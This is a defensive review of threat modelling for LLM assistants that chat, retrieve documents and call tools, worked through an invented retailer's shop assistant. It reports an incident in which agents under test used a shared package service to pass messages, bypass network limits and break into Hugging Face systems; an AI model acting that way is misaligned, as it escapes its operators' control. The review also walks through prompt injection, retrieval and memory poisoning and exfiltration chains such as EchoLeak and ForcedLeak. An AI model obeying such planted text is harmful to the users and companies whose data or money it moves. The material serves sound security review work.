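# Threat modelling chat, retrieval and tool-using AI systems in one review

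## How chat, retrieval and tool use work, and how each is attacked

Threat modelling means working out how someone could misuse a system and deciding what to do about it, ideally before the system goes live. Software engineers have done this systematically since the late 1990s, and have more recently begun applying it to assistants built on large language models, which are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such an assistant may chat with strangers, look up passages in a company's documents and act for the company through tools, which are functions such as sending an email or paying a refund. Each activity has its own weaknesses, and an attacker can sometimes exploit a weakness in one to cause harm through another.

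As an example, an invented retailer has an AI shop assistant on its website. The assistant chats with customers, retrieves help articles and past support tickets, and reads suppliers' web pages. It keeps memory, meaning text the system saves in one session and feeds back to the model in later ones. It can also look up orders, refund up to £200 and send email.

### One request from start to finish

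Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The retailer's software starts the model's input with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions about tone, refund rules and available tools. It adds saved memory, the conversation so far, any passages from the document store that look relevant, and the customer's message. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

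The model then produces more tokens, which may form an answer to the customer or a tool call. A tool call contains the name of a function and the details to fill in, such as an order number. The model cannot open the order database itself, so ordinary code around it runs the function and adds the result to the end of the same sequence. The model then runs again on the longer text. This time it may call the refund tool, and on the next round write a confirmation. A language model that chooses tools and continues from their results in a loop is an agent.

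*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the loop into six steps: receiving prompts, retrieving documents, reasoning, generating a tool call, executing it and returning the result. It classes the system prompt and the user's message as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents as partially trusted, since most research assumes that the operator controls the document store. This grading fits a personal assistant whose user is also its owner, but it fits the shop assistant badly, because anyone with a browser can use it and its ticket store is full of text that customers wrote.

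Developers use short markers called role tags to label each part of the sequence as system, user or tool text. Providers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions. The security of current assistants depends heavily on this ranking.

### How retrieval picks its passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up passages and places them in the model's input before the model answers. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into an offline phase, when the software builds an index, and an online phase, when a question arrives.

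To index documents, the software first cuts each one into chunks. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that large chunks blur the main point and small ones break up the meaning. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software stores the vectors in a database.

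When the customer asks about the kettle, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector *q*, and the software compares it with the vector *d* of each chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the vectors, so that only direction counts. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. As a simplified example with two numbers per vector, suppose the question is (0.8, 0.6), an article on damaged goods is (0.6, 0.8), one on delivery times is (1, 0) and the careers page is (−0.6, 0.8). Their scores against the question are 0.96, 0.8 and 0. If the developer has set K, the number of top-scoring chunks to take, to 2, the system selects the two articles and leaves out the careers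 page. Many systems run a second, finer ranking before the final choice. The software then pastes the text of the selected chunks into the prompt.

Space in the prompt is limited, so including one passage may push another out. Palanisamy and colleagues single out this packing step as an understudied weak point because the order and truncation of passages can change the answer.

The formula does not account for who wrote a passage, whether it is true or whether this customer may read it. Other code has to check those things if they matter.

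### Instructions and data in one stream

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which a developer's prompt asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate some text, but the text contained instructions to ignore that request and write something else. GPT-3 followed the instructions in the text. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem "prompt injection" and compared it to SQL injection, which seemed an obvious parallel.

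SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. A careless program builds a command by inserting a visitor's text directly into it. If the visitor types database syntax where the program expected a name, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the visitor's text separately as a value, which the database never treats as a command. Willison hoped that models might one day accept instructions and data through separate channels in the same way. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post calling this separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

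The UK National Cyber Security Centre has since argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection does harm. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database executes instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query. A fix for SQL injection can enforce that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because all it does is predict the next token from the text so far. Detecting injections, training models to favour real instructions and marking passages as data are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. An engineer who treats prompt injection like SQL injection will look for a single complete fix, and may build as if it existed. David C advises reducing the likelihood and the damage of attacks, and reconsidering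 the use of a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

Measurements support this fairly well. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, built the first formal measure of the separation and found that every model they tested fell short. Better prompts and extra training either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are old now, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a reason to expect the same problem in newer ones. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Only the tags varied, so the classifier could learn nothing else. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.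 On average, the classifier gave an 85% probability that the model's own reasoning was reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed every tag and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text, so the style of the writing had overridden the label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

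There is also a mathematical argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model turns the word "send" into the same vector whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. They ask how well the best possible guesser could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's representations. With both kinds equally common, its error rate is

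$$P_e=\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text look identical to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the guesser still errs 5% of the time, and only complete separation brings the error to zero. From this and two further steps they conclude that no safeguard working entirely inside the shared pipeline can guarantee protection. One step is weaker than the word "theorem" suggests. The overlap is plain for the vectors of single words, but for the model's deeper states, where context has already mixed in, Pant and colleagues assume it. Nor does the absence of a guarantee tell anyone how often a given defence fails.

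Their list of designs that escape the result is more useful to a reviewer. Two require a different kind of model, with either separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text or hard limits on which text can influence which. The third, which an ordinary development team can build, is a policy engine outside the model that decides whether a tool call goes ahead. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the role labels and delimiters that teams already use as good engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary.

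### The basic attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model. In the simplest case on the shop assistant, a customer persuades the model to give a refund that the rules do not allow (path A). The text need not look like a command. In *PHANTOM-B*, the threat-modelling consultant Adam Shostack (2026) imagines an expense claim that includes a story about a grandmother who found it wiser to approve her employees' odd expenses than to argue. A model that processes claims with no other control might well pay the claim.

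Injection is indirect when the instructions sit in content that the model reads while working. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the idea and showed it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text on a web page could steer the model while remaining invisible to the person reading the page. The attacker needs no account and no contact with the victim. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that became public in 2025, allowed this kind of injection. In October 2026 Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* relayed a case from the security firm Check Point, in which a company had set agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. Intruders wrote an instruction into a free-text field of their web requests, and the agent that read the log followed it and stopped recording their activity.

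Poisoning a document store means planting text there for retrieval to find. If the text contains instructions, the attack is a form of indirect injection. The text may instead contain only false statements, for example that the retailer refunds kettles without asking for them back. A model working as designed will repeat these, and a filter that looks for commands will miss them. According to Mu and colleagues, a poisoned passage must score high enough against the target question to reach the top K, and must then influence the output once it is in the prompt. In path B, an attacker files a support ticket, the retailer's software indexes it, retrieval brings it into a different customer's session, and the assistant emails customer data to an outsider.

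Retrieval can also fail without any text from an attacker. In path D, a customer asks an innocent question, the best match is a staff-only article, and the assistant quotes it. The security consultant GTKlondike writes in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* that a model has no concept of authorisation and that a user can potentially extract anything that reaches it. The mistake is much older than language models. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) already listed servers that return data without checking the client's rights, which lets the client reach whatever the server can.

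In tool misuse, an agent uses a tool it legitimately has for a purpose its operator never intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), from researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, examines eleven real attacks on agents, and in all eleven information flowed where it should not have. In one, instructions hidden in a code file led Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to read secret keys and send them out through a network command. The product required human approval for many risky commands but had mistakenly exempted this one. Attackers can also exploit tool descriptions, since the model reads them. Many agents connect to tools through MCP, a common standard. The vendor Ox Security examined software components between July and October 2026 and found injection or doctored tools in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious, according to Infosecurity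 Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Because that figure covers only flagged servers, it does not show how common the problem is among all MCP servers.

Memory poisoning plants text in what the assistant saves for later. An ordinary injection usually loses its effect when the session ends, but a poisoned memory can come back weeks later in a conversation the attacker has no part in. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts a case in which an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the memory feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server. In Path C, a supplier's page similarly plants a note in the shop assistant's memory, and the note causes a refund in a later session. For now, mostly security researchers are demonstrating the technique, according to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and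 who is at risk?*

### The confused deputy

In paths A, B and C, the assistant has the right to issue refunds and send the retailer's email, but the attacker does not. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority, meaning its permission to read, change or send things, on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

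Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, itself and the user, and no way to keep them apart. It should have written the statistics on its own authority and the debugging output on the user's. He also observed that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. A retailer makes the same sort of change when it adds an email tool to an assistant that previously only answered questions. The assistant can become dangerous even if nobody changes the prompt or the model.

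His remedy was the capability, a token that names a file and carries the permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having a right to that file. David C thinks methods like this can fix classical confused deputies, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Reviewers should therefore assume that a successful injection lets the attacker directly use every tool the model can call.

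### Threat modelling and STRIDE

Threat modelling commonly follows four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? Shostack argues that the same questions apply to language models and agents.

The usual answer to the opening question is a data-flow diagram, which shows the outside parties, the running programs and the data stores, with arrows for the data moving between them. Lines across the arrows mark trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one. GTKlondike's diagram of a typical application has three trust boundaries, which separate the model from the outside world, from the functions it can call and from private data. Data crossing the outermost boundary needs checking in both directions, because anyone who can influence the model's input can influence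 its output. Shostack finds that such diagrams need no new symbols for language models.

To work out what can go wrong, many teams use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg described it in a paper for colleagues at Microsoft in April 1999. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the paper was not public for more than a decade. The method spread in the meantime, helped by articles such as *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, which paired the list with data-flow diagrams.

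| Category | Meaning | On the shop assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A visitor passes as another customer to see their orders |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | A supplier's page alters the assistant's memory |
| Repudiation | Acting without leaving a trace | A refund goes out and no log shows which text led to it |
| Information disclosure | Showing data to the wrong person | A customer receives a staff-only article |
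| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Floods of long messages tie the assistant up |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A customer gets a refund that only staff could approve |

The STRIDE categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the list is not a rigorous classification, because an attacker who gains extra rights may well go on to tamper with data. Path C is tampering when the note enters memory and elevation of privilege when the refund goes out. Which label a team writes down matters little as long as it finds both threats.

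A more serious complaint is that reviewers using STRIDE may overlook faults peculiar to language models. Shostack's PHANTOM-B is a companion list that covers them. It starts with prompt injection and also includes hallucination (output at odds with the facts) and over-reliance on the model. He intends it for the parts of the diagram that contain a language model, and keeps STRIDE for the system as a whole.

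## Why three separate reviews miss attacks that one review finds

Three people could review the shop assistant separately, with one testing what customers can talk it into, another checking the document store, and a third checking the tools. All three could work carefully and still find no fault on path B, where an attacker's support ticket leads the assistant to email customer data to an outsider. The customer in the chat asks an ordinary question, the assistant has permission to read past tickets, and it has an email tool because the retailer wants it to send email. The attack depends on the order in which these permitted steps happen, which none of the three reviewers checks.

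### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails, files and chats they can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found a flaw that let an outsider steal some of this material by sending an employee a single email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the flaw, which they named EchoLeak, worked.

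The email contained instructions worded as if for its human reader, and it never mentioned an AI. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but it missed the email. The email also covered a range of common office topics, so that some chunk of it would resemble whatever the employee later asked about. When the employee asked Copilot about one of those topics, retrieval placed the email in the prompt beside internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in the prompt and writing it into the web address of an image in its answer.

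The attack got past two more safeguards. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed links written in a less common format. The employee's browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from any site on request. The service passed the address, which contained the secret, to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click on anything, and Copilot's answer did not mention the email, because the attacker had included an instruction to leave it out.

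Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and listed it in the public catalogue of software flaws in June as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft had no evidence of real attacks, and the catalogue entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". Willison (2025) called the technique an extended variant of a theft already seen in a dozen products, so it was less novel than the publicity suggested.

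In *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026), Schneider, a security architect, applies STRIDE to each component of an assistant like Copilot and finds few problems. Access to the mailbox requires a login, the software filters what it retrieves, only authorised people can reach the model, and the connectors to other systems check permissions. Applying the same list of threats to the whole route from email to leak does reveal the problem. Schneider's later talk, *Every Component Passed Review*, argues that the failure was not a bug.

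A link filter that misses some links has a bug, and arguably so does an approved service that will fetch anything. A specialist who tested either one thoroughly could have found the fault, and fixing it would have broken this attack chain. But Ravia's team had found other ways out, including one through SharePoint, so a single repair might not have been enough. The component reviews don't cover why a stranger's email should be able to affect what the model does with confidential files in the same prompt. Ravia uses the term "LLM Scope Violation" for cases where untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. A reviewer who follows the email from the mailbox onwards has to consider this problem, because the email and the files meet in the prompt.

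### Testing retrieval and action together

EchoLeak shows that such a chain is possible, but a single successful attack cannot show how often one would work. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. Most experiments on indirect injection start with the malicious text already in the model's context, but they also tested whether the text would be retrieved.

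They used 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and 100 questions for each. For every question they planted one text and checked whether the retriever ranked it in the top five. Text containing only the attacker's instructions never reached the top five. They then added a short string of tokens to the front, chosen by an automated search to bring the text's vector closer to the question's. In most collections, five to ten tokens were enough for nearly perfect retrieval. In the hardest, around 15 tokens usually brought the rate above 80%. On a collection of financial questions, the method worked against all eight embedding models tested, and with OpenAI's model it cost about $0.21 per question.

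A planted text enters the top five if it scores higher than the fifth-best genuine passage. In the largest collection, that passage's similarity to the question was about 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. The shop assistant is therefore easiest to hijack on questions that few help articles answer well. The attacker also needs a good guess at the question and the embedding model. Text tuned on one small open model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the retriever used OpenAI's model.

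Chang and colleagues then built an email assistant on the published emails of the energy company Enron. They wrote a malicious email for each of ten questions and ran every test five times. In one test, the email was meant to make the assistant run a program that stole secret login keys. They compared a single agent with a team in which a coordinator hands out work to other agents. They also compared the full test, which included retrieval, with a simpler one in which they assumed the malicious instructions were already in context. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded. The ranges cover two versions of the tuned email, one of which also repeated the user's question.

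| Model and set-up | Instructions assumed in context | Full test with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one agent | 2% | 2–4% |
| GPT-4o, several agents | 58% | 72–80% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one agent | 4% | 22–26% |
| GPT-4o-mini, several agents | 54% | 36–42% |

The rise from 2% to 80% is a poor measure of the effect of testing the whole system, because retrieval explains little of it. With the instructions in context both times, going from one agent to several already raised GPT-4o's rate from 2% to 58%. Chang and colleagues also reworded the malicious text for the team of agents, so the number of agents was not the only difference. The remaining rise, from 58% to 80%, cannot come from retrieval delivering the text, since the text was already in context in the simpler test. The words added for the retriever may also have made the email look more relevant to the model. Chance may have contributed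 too, as the 58% figure had a standard deviation of 18 points over the five repeats. For GPT-4o-mini in a team, the full test gave a lower rate than the simpler one.

A result from one set-up is still weak evidence about another. Someone who tested GPT-4o as a single agent would have reported a 2% risk of running the program, but the same model in a team ran it in most attempts. The type of harm mattered just as much. The single GPT-4o agent that almost never ran the program sent a phishing link to every contact in the mailbox in 92% to 98% of runs. Chang and colleagues suggest that it refused to act on text that looked openly harmful but went ahead with routine email. The shop assistant sends email but runs no programs, so its reviewers should worry about the phishing result.

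These experiments have limits. GPT-4o is now an old model, and ten questions about one person's mailbox is a small sample. Chang and colleagues tested only retrieval by embeddings. Many companies combine it with keyword search or re-rank the results, which might weaken the attack.

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, fill part of that gap. They planted pages for 300 scientific claims, using four simple tricks such as stuffing the title with search terms. The pages reached the top ten in 94% of cases with keyword search and 92% with a hybrid, although the hybrid used an older technique than today's embedding models. In a follow-up they gave 104 of the planted pages to two small models that were checking facts, and could not confirm a single case in which a model obeyed. The two experiments show how a partial test can mislead in either direction. The chance that a planted text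 takes control is

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{obeyed}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

where the last term means the chance that the model obeys the text once it has retrieved it. In Chang and colleagues' collections the first factor was zero for untuned text, however obedient the model. In Zhou and colleagues' follow-up the pages were all in the prompt, and it was obedience that was missing. Their proposed filter kept about five in six of the planted pages out of the prompt, but since no attack had succeeded without it, they could not say that it prevented any.

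For newer models, the best evidence comes from *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), which tested 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in October 2026. The attack roughly combines paths B and C. A document in the store, disguised as a compliance rule, contains an instruction to copy outgoing email to an outside address. In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up such rules and save them to memory. Two unrelated sessions follow, and in the fourth the user asks for a draft of a project email. Seven models leaked the email in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more leaked it in some runs. Leong had earlier screened 21 models without the malicious document in the store and found no leaks in 210 runs, a result that on its own would have made the models look safe.

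The set-up favoured the attacker. The store held only three documents, the tools were simulated and the user had asked the agent to save whatever rules it found. The rates show what these models may do once the malicious text reaches them, but not how often it would reach them in a real company. Leong also tested a filter on the user's messages, which a chat reviewer might well recommend. On nine models with downloadable weights, the attack succeeded in 320 of 360 runs with the filter and 319 without it. The malicious text came in through retrieval, which the filter did not check.

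### Three ways the parts interact

In the simplest kind of interaction, one part of the system supplies what the next part needs. In EchoLeak, retrieval supplied the model with both the instructions and the secrets, and the model supplied the browser with an address to load. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied this with skills, which are packaged procedures that an agent can use. In 150 cases, it paired a skill that could only find things with one that could only act on them. GPT-5.5 caused harm in 1.6% of runs with only the acting skill and in 48.1% with both. The first figure is low partly by design, since neither skill could complete the attack alone. The differences between models are more informative. With both skills, DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in none.

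Passing data between tools can expose it even when it stays inside the company. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a planning tool that receives confidential data from another step but lacks the access controls that data requires. In the shop assistant, the order lookup gives the email tool data that an attacker would want to steal.

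A part can also remove the context that another part needs to judge a request. Chang and colleagues think this is why the team of agents did so badly. The agent that runs programs gets the code from a teammate, and sees neither the email it came from nor the user's question. They did not test this explanation, but Xie and colleagues tested something close to it. They asked agents 401 times to install a harmful skill, with and without a prior favourable verdict from a security-review skill. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor Claude Opus 4.6 ever installed it without the verdict. With the verdict, Opus 4.5 always installed it and Opus 4.6 did so 25% of the time. Opus 4.5 had resisted every combination of finding and acting, so a model that withstands one kind of interaction may fail every time against another.

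The shop assistant's refund tool has a similar problem to the agent that runs programs. It receives an order number and an amount, but nothing that shows whether the request came from a customer or from a supplier's web page.

In the last kind, text that the system stores in one session takes effect in a later one. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) treats this gap between planting and activation as a recurring feature of attacks on agents, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reports that the attacks have grown from two stages to five. A reviewer who tests only the first session sees the assistant save a note and do no harm, while one who tests only the later session with an empty memory misses the attack because the stored text isn't there.

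Even a test that covers both sessions can make a model look resistant when it isn't. In Leong's experiment, GPT-5.4 saved the attacker's rule in all 40 runs and leaked nothing, but the user had asked only for a draft and the model sent no email. When Leong supplied the content and asked the model to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked it in all 20 runs. Harm can also come later within a single task. In *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a current coding agent paid an undue refund three steps after it read the planted text.

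A fix to either storage or retrieval can also fail because of the other. Leong removed the tool that reads saved facts back from memory, and this stopped the attack on eight of the nine models with downloadable weights. In a further test, three other models retrieved the malicious document again from the document store and leaked in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs, so a reviewer who looked only at memory would have considered the fault fixed when it was not.

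### The case for separate reviews

Separate reviews examine each part in more depth. A reviewer who traces EchoLeak's whole route on a diagram would probably note that a filter removes outside links, and move on. Someone has to concentrate on that filter to discover that it misses one way of writing them. Similarly, in the first round of tests in Leong's project, a bug made the memory tool save a label and discard the attacker's rule, so GPT-5.1 looked safe. With the bug fixed, the model leaked in ten of ten runs. When Leong put the bug back, it leaked in none. The test of the whole chain had given a false result, and explaining it required inspecting the memory tool.

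Separate reviews also take less work. Ten tools need ten separate checks, but they can run in 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered triples, even if no tool appears twice. Most of these sequences are harmless, and no team will check them all. A team doing a joint review has to choose which ones to follow, and may choose badly. It may also find faults that have no obvious owner because they lie in the route between several components, whereas a fault in one component usually has one.

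A tool reviewer working alone can assume that an attacker chooses every call the model makes. The refund tool's own code must then check each order against the refund rules, whether the request began in a chat, a ticket or a supplier's page. This would stop path A and many versions of path C, and every system with tools should have such a check. But it leaves two gaps. First, data can leave by a route that nobody thinks of as a tool. Copilot could not send email by itself, as Reddy and Gujral point out, and the secret left when a browser loaded a picture. Second, a call can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. If a supplier's page triggers a refund on an order that qualifies, but whose owner never asked for one, the tool's code will allow it.

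Chat, retrieval and tool use are also getting harder to separate. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which retrieval is itself a tool: the model decides when to search, writes the query and may search again after reading the results. Someone also has to review the code that assembles all this into a prompt. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* calls that code a separate security boundary. It reports, without giving figures, that many teams find failures more likely in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries.

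The evidence for joint reviews is indirect. None of these studies compared the findings of two groups reviewing the same system, one as a whole and the other in parts. The experiments show that attacks cross from part to part, which is a good reason to look there, but they do not show that a joint review would notice the attacks in time. Schneider's support for the method comes from his own consulting work, and he presents it as an addition to component reviews. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists security guarantees for whole applications as an open problem, so a joint review cannot provide such a guarantee either. It makes sense for the joint review to find the attack routes that matter and for specialists to test the individual links on them. A retailer with money for only one of the two would still do well to start with the refund tool's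 own checks.

### When a separate review is enough

Many systems lack one of the three parts. If a help bot answers only from public articles that staff wrote, and has no tools or memory, a reviewer can concentrate on whether its answers are right and what people can get it to say. An assistant that drafts text for one person and reads nothing that anyone else wrote has no route for indirect injection.

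Willison offers a quick test for systems in between. Data theft like EchoLeak requires access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, so a system that lacks any one of these is safe from it. Links and images count as ways out, as well as tools. The test covers only theft, but in path C the retailer loses money even though nobody steals data. A reviewer should also ask whether text from an untrusted source could lead the model to change anything that matters, such as an order, a payment or its own memory.

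Separate reviews can find two of the shop assistant's four paths. A tool reviewer can find path A by checking whether the refund code enforces the rules or leaves them to the model. A retrieval reviewer can find path D by checking whether the search enforces each reader's permissions, but only if the reviewer knows that customers will be among the readers. If the retailer built the search for its staff and connected it to the public chat a year later, a review that was correct at first would now be out of date. Finding paths B and C requires following a piece of text from the person who wrote it, through storage, to someone else's session.

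## Drawing the system: who can write to it and what it can do

To trace a piece of text from its author into someone else's session, a reviewer needs a map of everywhere the text can go. Development teams usually have diagrams, but these tend to show which component calls which and omit who can write text to each one. The first working step of a joint review is to inventory the system and draw a diagram from the inventory.

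The inventory starts with the harms the system must never cause. It then lists every source of text that can reach the model, the people who can write to each source, the places where text is stored, the tools, and the ways data can leave the system.

### Harms, sources and writers

Microsoft advises teams to begin with what they are protecting and to ask which actions the system should never take. For the shop assistant, three answers cover all four paths. It must never pay a refund that the rules forbid or that the order's owner did not ask for (paths A and C), never give one customer's data to anyone else (path B), and never show staff-only material to a customer (path D). Unlike "unsafe behaviour", these are specific enough for someone to check in the logs. Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect less tangible things, such as correct answers. A retailer that worries about bad advice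 on returns should add that to the list.

Text enters the system through the chat, retrieved passages and web pages, and less obviously through tool results and tool descriptions. Schneider warns that a vendor can submit a harmless tool description for approval and change it a week later.

Beside each source, the reviewer lists everyone who can write to it. A common error is to name the owner instead, which does the most damage with the ticket store. Someone marks it as internal and trusted because it sits on the company's own servers and staff use it all day, but customers write much of its content. Zenity Labs describes an example involving Cursor, a coding assistant that can read a company's tickets in the tracking system Jira. Many companies automatically copy tickets into Jira from their customer-support software, so anyone who emails their support address can put text in front of the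 developers' assistant.

The Hacker News (2025) reported a similar flaw, called ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce assistant. The attacker submitted hidden instructions through a public web form for sales enquiries, and they took effect when an employee asked the assistant about the enquiry. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the form's description field accepted up to 42,000 characters, ample room for instructions.

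Even a company's own database can contain text written by outsiders. The shop assistant's order lookup returns an amount and a date from the retailer's records, along with a delivery note that the customer typed. The reviewer should separately list any fields that outsiders can write to.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) divides sources into authenticated ones, such as logged-in users, and unauthenticated ones, such as web pages. The distinction helps the retailer decide whose orders a person may see. But a login only identifies who wrote a message, and anyone can open an account with an online shop, so logged-in customers could still be attackers.

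### Stores, tools and exits

A store is anything that keeps text after a session ends, including the document index, the memory, caches and logs. For each store, the reviewer notes who can write to it and whose sessions the text may later reach.

Shared infrastructure also belongs on the list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI was training and testing agents internally with some safeguards off. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a service that supplied software packages. They used it to pass messages to one another and bypass limits on their network access, and they went on to break into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. A diagram that showed the service only as a source of packages would have missed that it was also a store and an exit.

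The reviewer records each tool's authority and the identity it runs under, which is the account whose permissions the receiving system checks. Willison (2025) relays a scenario from General Analysis that shows why the identity matters. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The database has rules about who may see which rows, but the assistant connects through a service account that bypasses all of them. Instructions in a customer's ticket could therefore make the assistant retrieve data that no customer should see. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes a demonstration on Atlassian's software in which instructions in an outsider's ticket were carried out with the privileges of the support engineer who processed it.

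OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests recording each agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something independent has to decide. For the refund tool, this is £200 multiplied by the number of orders it can reach, because the £200 limit applies to each refund and nothing in the shop assistant's code limits the number of refunds.

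The last part of the inventory covers exits, the routes by which data can leave the system. EchoLeak used an image that loaded automatically, and the attack on ChatGPT's memory feature used one that was also invisible. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) counts any web request, or a link that a user might click, as a possible exit. Lists of approved addresses go out of date. ForcedLeak sent its data to an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's approved list and that anyone could buy for as little as $5.

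### The shop assistant in full

The first table lists the shop assistant's sources and stores.

| Source of text | Who can write to it | Where it stays | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developers | Code repository | Developers |
| Tool descriptions | Developers and software vendors | Code repository or the vendor's server | Developers |
| Chat messages | Anyone with a browser | Logs | That customer and staff |
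| Help articles | Staff | Document index | Everyone, apart from the staff-only ones |
| Support tickets | Anyone who emails support, and staff | Document index | The customer concerned and staff |
| Supplier pages | The supplier, and anyone who breaks into its site | Supplier's site, sometimes with notes in memory | Everyone |
| Order records | The ordering system, and customers in the delivery note | Order database | The customer concerned and staff |
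| Memory | The model, and so anyone whose text it has read | Memory store, shared by all sessions | Nobody has set a rule |

The second lists its tools and exits. Most of the tools run under one service account with broad permissions. This is convenient to build, but the systems behind the tools cannot distinguish one customer's request from another's.

| Tool or exit | What it can do | Identity | Where data or money can go |
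|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Read all articles and tickets, including staff-only ones | Service account | Into the prompt |
| Order lookup | Read any order, given its number | Service account | Into the prompt |
| Refund | Pay up to £200 per refund | Service account | To the card used for the order |
| Email | Send any text to any address | Retailer's support address | Anywhere |
| Page reader | Request any page on suppliers' sites | Retailer's server | To the supplier's site, inside the requested address |
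| Memory tool | Save and read shared notes | Service account | Into later sessions |
| Chat reply | Show text, links and images | Customer's browser | To the customer, and to any site that an image or link points to |

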